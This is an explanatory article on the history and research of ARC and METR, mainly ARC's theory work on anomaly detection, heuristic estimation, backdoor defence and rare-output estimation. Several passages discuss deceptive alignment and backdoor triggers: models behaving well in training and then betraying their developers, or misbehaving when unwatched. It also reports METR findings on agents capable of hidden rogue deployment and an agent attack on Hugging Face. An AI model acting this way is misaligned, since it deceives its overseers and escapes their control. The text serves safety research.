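The team kept its relationships with the companies, and METR has since run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. METR's short notices about the split do not include detailed terms, the amount of money that went with the team or a list of the new board's members.

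### The reasons for leaving

Calling the time at ARC an incubation suggests that ARC always meant the team to leave, and ARC did keep the project separate from its theory work almost from the beginning. But Barnes is unlikely to have had a departure date in mind, because in 2022 she was telling applicants that she was unsure of her long-term hiring plans and expected to change direction a lot. By the time the team left in the autumn of 2023, it had published a full report, worked with two leading AI companies and begun advising companies on policy, and it could probably stand on its own.

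The difference in the teams' work explains more of the split. Barnes needed programmers who could quickly build and rebuild a web interface, and contractors willing to spend their days watching models fail. She discouraged applicants who wanted hard algorithmic problems, though they might have enjoyed ARC's theoretical work. ARC's theorists could reject a method on paper, while evaluators had to test what a particular model did, then test again when the next model came out. Few of either team's results were much use to the other.

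Christiano may also have been glad of the change, though this is only a guess. He had given up managing a team at OpenAI to do more theory, but at ARC he had become responsible for a team that did other work.

Funding is a weaker explanation. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, a page on a charitable donation site, already invited people to support the evaluations project while it was part of ARC, so donors who cared about testing did not need a new charity. Large funders may have preferred a separate organisation. METR announced its first institutional-scale funding in October 2024, ten months after it took its new name. The money came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR has since received money from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and a small contract from the European AI Office. A government seems more likely to fund a specialist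 testing organisation than one half of a theory institute. But all this funding came after the split, so it is better evidence of what the split made possible than of why it happened.

Leaving ARC did little to make the evaluations team more independent of the AI companies, though the hope of independence sounds like a good reason to leave. ARC was already a nonprofit outside the companies. Its ties to them were personal: Christiano and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who advised the project, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model the team tested. Moving to METR did not change Barnes's past connection to OpenAI.

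The team also still depended on the companies for access to non-public models. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. In 2024, after some people had started calling METR an auditor, Barnes wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. METR saw what the companies agreed to show it, without an auditor's usual right to see their records.

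### METR by late 2026

METR is now a much larger and more public organisation than ARC. Its website lists 27 technical and 6 operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. For its first Frontier Risk Report (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In 2023 the team's agents had mostly failed to set up a single server. METR also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate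 written testimony about it in September. Its technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report.

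## How did the theory team move from latent knowledge to explaining neural networks?

While Barnes and her colleagues were testing models, ARC's theory team pursued the approach that had interested it most at the end of the ELK report, asking why a model's answers are consistent with each other. By November 2022 Christiano and Xu had shifted almost entirely to this approach. Christiano explained it that month in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal post on ARC's website.

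To predict a video of a diamond sitting safely in a vault, a network must get millions of pixels right, show the same object consistently across several cameras, and keep the diamond looking the same from one minute to the next. Something in the network's weights, together with the kind of inputs it receives, must produce this pattern. If researchers knew the cause, they could check whether it also produced the network's prediction of a safe-looking diamond in a new case. If a robber swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video would look the same but have a different cause.

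In the ELK report, developers train a reporter on people's answers and may end up with a human simulator. In this approach, they would instead need an explanation of the predictor's normal behaviour and a test of whether that explanation still holds. Christiano wanted a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the predictor's particular weights produce this behaviour on these inputs. It would not be enough to say that the predictor expects steady diamonds because developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put. The same training also produced its predictions about tampered cameras, so that explanation doesn't distinguish the two cases.

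He didn't expect the explanation to be a proof. A predictor that simulates atoms and photons might show diamonds staying where they are for reasons nobody could derive rigorously. ARC needed a kind of explanation that was weaker than a proof but still gave a reason, and it had no adequate definition of one.

### Estimates without proof

Mathematicians already reason this way when they can't prove a statement but can work out what answer to expect. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked how to make the practice exact. The basic rule is to estimate the chance that two events both happen by multiplying their probabilities, as if they were independent, when nothing is known about how they are related, and to revise the estimate if a connection is found. They did not claim to have invented the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated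 in much the same form in 2012.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But the chance that a number near x is prime is about 1 in ln x (the natural logarithm of x), or about 1 in 14 near one million. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be 1/(ln x)², or about 1 in 190 near one million. Adding up these chances for every x up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs. Christiano and colleagues give a simpler formula that applies the chance at the top of the range to every number, which gives about 5,240.

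The two events are in fact related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two-thirds of all numbers are not multiples of 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has only a one-in-two chance of not being a multiple of 3. This is because x leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 1 makes x + 2 a multiple of 3. These two corrections multiply the estimate by 2 and then by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and larger primes change the estimate less and less. The factors for all the primes multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the corrected estimate is about 1 per cent too high.

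The rule can also go badly wrong. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, just as many as twin primes. But one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish bad luck, such as finding no twin primes in a short range where the rule predicts a pair, from the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. The probabilities account only for bad luck, so even an estimate of 100 per cent is open to revision.

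They work through a longer series of revisions for Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For fourth powers, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Ruling out the small case a = 6 lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Any solution can be scaled up to give others, so counting only those with no common factor lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for their remainders when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. Checking a modest number of other small cases makes it 99.99 per cent likely that there is no solution.

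The first estimate for cubes is that a solution almost certainly exists. But an equation known for centuries turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, the estimate falls from 100 per cent to zero.

### The heuristic estimator

A proof checker is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for reasoned estimates, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value, even if there are no arguments. It has to weigh the arguments together because they can conflict and no single one is final.

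They wanted an estimator to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and the same holds for multiples.
- It respects proofs. After seeing a proof that a quantity is at least zero, for example, it never gives a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it sees.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change them either.
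- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of X times Y is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint of the range proved for a quantity. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The sensible guess for A times B is a quarter, but the midpoint is a half. The candidate also gives a half for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four products must equal 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

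Even a good estimator will sometimes become less accurate when given more information. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone who wanted the estimate to be wrong could choose arguments that have this effect.

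Christiano and colleagues proposed logical circuits as a simple setting for the problem. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. In their small example, treating every gate as independent gives 47 per cent, but the right answer is 25 per cent, because two of the gates share an input. An estimator can improve by tracking such correlations. The best such method they could write down often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

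One could also estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 by running it on many random inputs. Christiano and colleagues wanted another method for two reasons. Sampling is impractical for very rare events, since it would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². They also thought that an estimate based on the circuit's structure would help explain why it outputs 1 as often as it does. Both reasons matter for alignment, because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to turn up in tests, and a normal-looking output may have an abnormal cause.

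The plan also depends on such reasons existing. Christiano and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument that makes it plausible, which would mean that no such statement is true by sheer coincidence.

Later work refined the definition but did not produce the estimator. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman studied the properties for circuits, particularly those about sums and proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimates are too low, it should already have raised them.

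### Detecting an abnormal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal internal reason. On *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, a page of its website, ARC calls formal explanations, used in this way, the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report. In Christiano's post the procedure for the diamond runs as follows:

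1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and, with very few exceptions, is safe.
2. Find an explanation of why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond in these cases. It will usually combine many separate mechanisms.
3. Choose a small number, ε, that is larger than the share of these cases that could involve tampering.
4. Consider every selection of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. Any of these selections might be the complete set of good reasons.
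5. For a new case, find the selection that explains the least of the safe-looking prediction. If it fails to explain the prediction, treat the case as suspicious.

Suppose that mechanism P accounts for 90 per cent of the safe-looking predictions in the collected cases, Q for 9.9 per cent and R for 0.1 per cent, and that nobody knows which mechanism is tampering. If a selection of mechanisms can leave at most ε = 1 per cent of these predictions unexplained, it must include both P and Q but can leave out R. If a new case looks safe only because of R, the selection without R fails to explain it, and the system raises an alarm.

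The method will sometimes flag a harmless case. If a billion equally common mechanisms produce the behaviour and ε is one in a billion, a selection can leave out any one of them, so a normal case that depends on just that mechanism looks suspicious. Christiano thought such errors were mild and manageable. He worried more about good plans that are new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the collected cases, a defence that stops a thief is as unfamiliar as a tampered camera, and the system may flag both.

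Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that in most important cases people would want an AI to do something for an unusual reason. This is a strong objection, because part of the point of a very capable system is to find plans nobody has thought of. Christiano's most promising answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that one fact makes both readings look normal, whether a guard stopped a thief or no thief came. A robber has to fool each sensor separately. The system would therefore look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and check whether that still explains why they agree. ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

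Christiano hoped the method would also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it can do so without being corrected. He imagined a video predictor that aims to make paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because it concludes that its survival depends on it. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network produce both behaviours, but for different reasons. If that difference triggered an alarm, people could shut the system down and retrain it. Christiano noted that this would not be enough in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

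By late 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into defining an explanation, and another third into using explanations to detect anomalies. The other main problem was finding explanations automatically. Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could do this, but he was still optimistic about the approach. In the examples where finding an explanation looked hopeless, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn an honest reporter, even from correct labels, so those examples might defeat every approach to ELK. If finding explanations were the only obstacle left, ARC would at least have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem.

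He advised experimenters to work on anomaly detection rather than directly on ELK, because current models already provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many kinds of detector on a set of language models. Some separated normal from abnormal cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston et al. thought the techniques might be good enough for low-stakes uses. Their detectors flagged cases that differed substantially from the training environment, without using the kind of explanation ARC was looking for. The result is therefore discouraging for simple versions of the idea but does not test ARC's own version.

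### The matrix completion prizes

An estimator for neural networks also has to be fast. On 3 May 2023, in *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (paulfchristiano, 2023), Christiano offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two mathematical questions. The questions were closely related to one of the simplest cases in which ARC had found no reasonable linear-time estimator, meaning one whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

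For example, suppose A, B and C each have a variance of 1. A and B always move together, and so do B and C, but the correlation between A and C is unknown. The presumption of independence would set it to zero. But then the variance of A − B + C would be −1, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. No three quantities could have this table, or matrix, of correlations. A matrix without this fault is called positive semidefinite.

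In one question, Christiano asked for a fast way to tell whether such a table, with only some entries known, could be filled in to make it positive semidefinite. For a table with n rows and m known entries, the method had to run in time roughly proportional to n times m. ARC would also accept a proof that no such method exists, provided it rested on an assumption already in the literature. ARC asked for solutions about as clear and easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

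ARC closed the contest later that year. It had received several useful submissions but no complete solution, and it gave smaller awards, including $500 to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem. *Matrix completion prize results* described the contest as part of ARC's main work in 2023, which was to find out which properties an estimator could feasibly have and which ones its uses in alignment required. The 2022 list of six properties was therefore still provisional a year later.

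### The backdoor paper

Christiano had recommended backdoors as a clean test for anomaly detection. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on one or a few particular inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modeled the problem as a game and worked out when the defender can win.

The attacker chooses a function that sorts inputs into two classes and a way to draw inputs at random. A trigger is then picked at random. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same family that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description, and the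 attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and then remove the backdoor, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing, whether the defender can reliably win depends on how flexible the family of functions is. The family's VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is very small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. The defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers, learns a new function from it, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this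 with many samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a defender with a realistic limit on computing can still protect any family of functions that a computer can efficiently learn. Some families can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, though their example is contrived. They also showed that if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true, no efficient defender can protect the family of all reasonably sized logical circuits. Under those assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that a defender who reads every part of it does barely better than guessing.

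Their result on decision trees is the closest to what ARC wanted. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are random, each extra question halves the chance of reaching a given leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching a leaf at least 30 questions deep is less than one in a million. If an altered tree differs from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in one of the two trees. Since the trigger is random, it is very unlikely to do so in the original. The defender therefore runs the tree on the suspect input, counts the questions, and raises an alarm if there are too many. This takes no longer than using the tree once and requires no learning.

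Christiano and colleagues called defences of this kind mechanistic, because they look at how the function reached its answer on that input. The researchers had few other examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas would flag any input that gives some part of the formula a combination of values it rarely receives. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It goes wrong on only one input, but on random inputs each part receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender might get round this by rewriting the formula first.

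The paper also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment, where the trigger is a sign that training is over. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the comparison is imperfect. The trigger in their game is random, but the conditions under which a deceptive model misbehaves would depend on its training and design. They distrusted defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might carry over better, since it could detect the part of the model that recognises whether training is still under way.

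The result about scrambled circuits is awkward for ARC's worst-case method because it rules out an efficient detector that works on every circuit from its description alone. Christiano and colleagues replied that ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact kind of scrambling, although trained networks may well be obscure in a looser sense. They added that developers can also examine the whole training process, including the data, which might be enough to find the trigger. This makes the problem easier, but ARC's method might then have to use more than the finished network.

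### Rare outputs

In September 2024 Xu described a related problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post for the Alignment Research Center. Developers train a model to do well on average over a sample of inputs, which may do little to control very rare behaviour that could cause serious harm. Such behaviour matters if people use the model far more often than its developers tested it, or if the situations that trigger it become more common after release, for example because an attacker looks for them. Deceptive models are an especially hard case. Developers could try to define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model might meet in use, and then estimate how likely a disaster is over that distribution.

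Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this kind of estimation on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew inputs from eight artificial sources, including random hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, Spanish text fragments and a pattern whose letters spell ARCTHEORY. They asked how often a model would rank a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next token.

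They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source to find the true probabilities. Then, for each model and source, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always find nothing. They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling works out which input tokens make the target output more likely, and draws those tokens more often. It then gives each success less weight to make up for this.
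- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling also looks for inputs that produce the target, but it changes one token at a time and so can take account of how tokens work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other. A sample of 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
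- Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the target comes out on top.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p using the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is heavier for estimates that are too low. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. This suits the purpose because underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a simple formula and checked that the formula had not been fitted too closely to particular tokens.

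The two importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token, which is how Wu and Hilton represented plain sampling. The independent-token method did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the sources and held out the other four for testing. The overall results were similar for both halves, although they varied a good deal from source to source.

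Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method that applies the presumption of independence, did worse than methods that search for inputs producing the rare output. Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop methods of its kind, because developers already search for bad inputs and train on them in adversarial training, which fails when those inputs are too hard to find. Their example was a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often the output occurs by treating the function as random. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding examples might also give developers a new way to train a model to behave badly less often.

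The example shows that such cases exist, but not that a language model's dangerous behaviour would be one of them. Wu and Hilton's experiment was far from dangerous behaviour, because they drew each input token independently, which produces gibberish, and studied outputs of one token. They pointed out that developers could filter out a single dangerous token, whereas the behaviour people worry about probably involves long texts or actions in the world.

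Other researchers have since worked on the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests a method that searches for rare events among a trained model's internal states, with Quadratic Logit Decomposition as a baseline.

### Hilton's overview

Christiano had left ARC by April 2024. In an ARC post that June, Hilton described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as it should. On 23 October he published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Jacob_Hilton, 2024). He wrote that some of ARC's recent papers could be justified separately, but that a more unified vision lay behind them. He started with the general problem, narrowed it in four steps, and then showed where ARC's work fitted and which subproblems remained.

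ARC's plan relied on formal explanations of neural networks. Anomaly detection, its approach to latent knowledge, would use an explanation to tell people when a safe-looking prediction has an unfamiliar cause. Low probability estimation would use one to work out how often a model that passes every test would do something disastrous over a much wider range of inputs. ELK had started as ARC's whole research programme and was now one of the uses for a more general tool.

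ARC could study each use of explanations before it had a way to find them. The backdoor paper studied anomaly detection with functions much simpler than neural networks, and Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of rare outputs from a network's last internal state. Neither required a full explanation of a trained network. In 2022, Christiano had thought that finding one automatically might be impossible, and ARC still had no general method for doing so.

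## What has the theory team produced since 2025, and can its plan work?

David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he no longer believed that its plan for explaining neural networks would work. He explained why in three posts published between 30 April and 2 May 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The posts cover finding explanations, anomaly detection and low probability estimation. ARC supported him in writing them and pointed readers of its blog to them.

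Matolcsi thought the full plan had roughly no chance of working, while his colleagues usually put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. He admitted that he had never managed to describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, so he may have got parts of it wrong.

### Matolcsi's objections

ARC hoped to train an explanation alongside the model, using a fixed share of the model's training budget. The explanation would be in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and no human would need to understand it. Matolcsi's main worry was that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history. An explanation has to include this as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC called an empirical regularity. But an explanation that can include brute facts might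 also include "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to", and a deceptive model fits that description perfectly during testing.

Demanding a deeper explanation wherever one exists doesn't help either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for connecting the two facts could use up its budget rediscovering gravity before it found anything related to deception. ARC answered that the explanation needs to capture only as much as the model has learned, but Matolcsi never saw how to turn that into a procedure. This is his strongest argument, because it applies to any model trained on real data, whatever people want the explanation for.

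In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi doubted that ARC could define what counts as an unusual reason. Christiano had hoped to catch a deceptive model by noticing that its reasons for acting had changed after training. Matolcsi argued that a model which behaves well only to gain power, and later turns on its developers, has acted for the same reason throughout. A narrower definition of "reason" might catch the betrayal, but it would flag still more of the good new plans that had worried Christiano, such as building a swarm of tiny robots to defend the diamond against a robber's swarm. Matolcsi accepted that some definition in between might work, but he saw no reason one had to exist.

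ARC proposed telling tampering from novelty by deleting parts of an AI's plan and checking whether the predicted camera footage still makes sense. If the AI planned to tamper with the cameras, carrying out only half of the plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi thought the idea clever and possibly useful, but it fails when a robber also attacks the cameras. An honest AI then has to guard every camera as well as the diamond, so deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed and the footage contradicts itself, just as it would if the AI had tampered. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no answer to it.

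ARC also worked on an easier case, with a slow model that people trust and a fast one that they don't. The task is to notice when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model, so everyone agrees on what an anomaly is. Matolcsi's counterexample was a chess program that searches every possible continuation of the game, paired with a fast neural network that usually picks the same move. He could not imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search, so it was unclear what would explain their agreement or reveal a deliberately bad move.

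His objection to low probability estimation that ARC took most seriously was that the errors in an estimate can be larger than the probability being estimated. An estimate built from many approximations carries the errors of all of them. If those errors add up to one in a million, the estimate can't be used to tell a model that fails once in a billion uses from one that never fails.

### A sympathetic reading, and ARC's first replies

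Two weeks before Matolcsi's first post, Dmitry Vaintrob published on the same forum *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an attempt to put the case for them in its strongest form. On a sympathetic reading, a heuristic argument is a way of stating which parts of a system to treat as noise and which to treat as independent of each other, given everything observed so far. Researchers could learn a lot by testing which of these assumptions hold in real networks, long before anyone has a general formal language for heuristic arguments. This makes the research worth doing, but it does not resolve Matolcsi's doubts about the full plan.

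One of ARC's researchers made a similar argument in reply to Matolcsi. He thought the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, a framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which he expected would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires a way to handle brute facts. After talking it over with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use could avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. He still preferred to work out formal explanations first, because that would make the problem of brute facts more concrete.

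Another defender pointed out that ordinary training already makes the choice Matolcsi thought was so hard. Gradient descent memorises "Barack Obama" and compresses observations of thousands of falling objects into something like a theory, because both reduce the error. A search for explanations might make the same choices if ARC scored it in the right way. Matolcsi rejected the parallel because training can produce a deceptive model, and the search would have to expose the deception even though the deception doesn't affect the model's performance in training.

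ARC meanwhile chose test cases without brute facts. One was a small network trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its accuracy depends only on mathematics, so in principle one can explain all of it. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed if a single method explained several such networks.

### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for how good an explanation had to be. That November, *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, 2025) proposed one, the matching sampling principle. The principle is ARC's conjecture that, given the same amount of computation, analysing a network's structure can predict its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs.

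Suppose a network with fixed weights takes a random input and outputs a number, and the goal is to estimate its average over all inputs. If the output is 1 when the network does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of catastrophe. The obvious method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then V/N, where V is the variance of the output. If the output is 1 half the time, V is a quarter, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point.

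The principle states that some algorithm can match this by analysis for any setting of the weights, if it is given the weights and a suitable explanation about as long as the weights. The algorithm may use as much computing as N runs of the network, and its expected squared error must be no more than V/N.

This has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. Neyman closed it by giving the network a second input, which he called the context, and asking for the average output in a context picked at random after the explanation is fixed. An explanation that captures the network's structure should help with most contexts, while a memorised answer helps with only one. He did not ask for accuracy in every context, because some contexts might make the average arbitrarily hard to estimate.

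Knowing that an explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it. In another version of the principle, a second process monitors the network and builds the explanation during training, with the same computing budget as the training itself. That would roughly double the cost of training, which Neyman considered a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### One in 10³⁰

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, illustrates why ARC wants to do better than testing. If developers run a model on a million random inputs and see no disaster, they can conclude that the failure rate is probably no more than a few in a million. That isn't good enough for a model that billions of people will use for years. Even if the true rate is 10⁻³⁰, a million tests have only about one chance in 10²⁴ of turning up a failure, so no feasible amount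 of testing could tell this model from a far more dangerous one.

If analysis of the model shows that a disaster requires three independent conditions at once, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, then the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. A million tests are too few to measure probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so the analysis has to supply those figures too. Neyman uses a milder example, in which each of the three conditions has a probability of one in a million. Estimating the product, 10⁻¹⁸, takes on the order of a million runs, compared with about 10¹⁸ by direct testing.

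The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If all three hold whenever the model concludes that nobody is watching, and it concludes this once in 10¹⁰ inputs, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times higher than the estimate of 10⁻³⁰. An explanation that missed this common cause would be worse than none, because it would make people confident in the wrong estimate. ARC's method therefore depends on its ability to find hidden connections, which a deceptive model is especially likely to have.

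### What counts as analysis

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from analysing the system rather than sampling its behaviour, but it has not formally defined the word. A talk by Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition is only partly formal, because one word in it is still informal.

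The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, illustrates the rule with a question about numbers. Each number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, gets −1. The question is what these values average over all numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

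If someone checks 100 of the numbers and finds 60 with +1 and 40 with −1, sampling gives an average of 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because nothing favours either sign. It treats different numbers as unrelated, so the 100 checked values don't change its estimate for the rest, and its estimate of the overall average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. Mathematicians have proved that the two signs are about equally common, so the estimator is right not to generalise from the lopsided sample here, but they have not proved that different numbers behave as if unrelated.

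The same caution seems wrong when the behaviour does have a pattern. If a circuit outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, and nothing in its structure seems to favour 1, a mechanistic estimator still predicts that it will output 1 on about half of the rest. The estimator is allowed to answer 1 only if someone gives it an explanation of why the circuit always outputs 1. ARC accepts this because it wants an estimator that cannot do well without an explanation of the circuit's behaviour.

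Neyman used another circuit to show how such an estimator could still keep up with sampling. The circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a simple analysis predicts 50. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs. If the gap has a cause, such as gates that share inputs, the explanation can include it. The gap may also be due to chance. Perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then includes the fact that only 10 bits matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations. If it can run only 512, it tries those and assumes an average output of one half for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

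That is a fairly small advantage, so ARC conjectures only that analysis can match sampling in general. It expects analysis to do much better on trained networks because they have far more structure to exploit.

One reader objected that sampling is too easy a standard, since more sophisticated kinds of sampling exist. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling had beaten the method based on independence. Neyman replied that a more sophisticated sampler can be treated as a new network whose average output is the quantity being estimated, and that the principle applies to that network too, so analysis should match any sampler. He thought this argument almost worked.

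### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's first success with the principle was a problem in geometry. A flat surface through the centre of a sphere cuts it in half. The problem is to find what fraction of the sphere lies on a chosen side of every cut when there are several cuts in random directions. For ten cuts the simple guess is 1 in 1,024, but the true figure depends on the angles between them. ARC's algorithm considers one cut at a time and after each step replaces the answer so far with the best simple polynomial approximation, which keeps the calculation within budget. The problem is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros.

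ARC next studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network in which each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer below and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem was to find the average output of an MLP with random weights on random inputs.

Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron's total input is 0 on average. Applying ReLU to that average gives 0, but the true average output is higher, because ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and keeps positive ones. If the input follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, tracking the variance as well gives the correct average of about 0.40. Deeper in the network the signals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks third-order and higher statistics, such as how lopsided the distribution is.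 Each additional order makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

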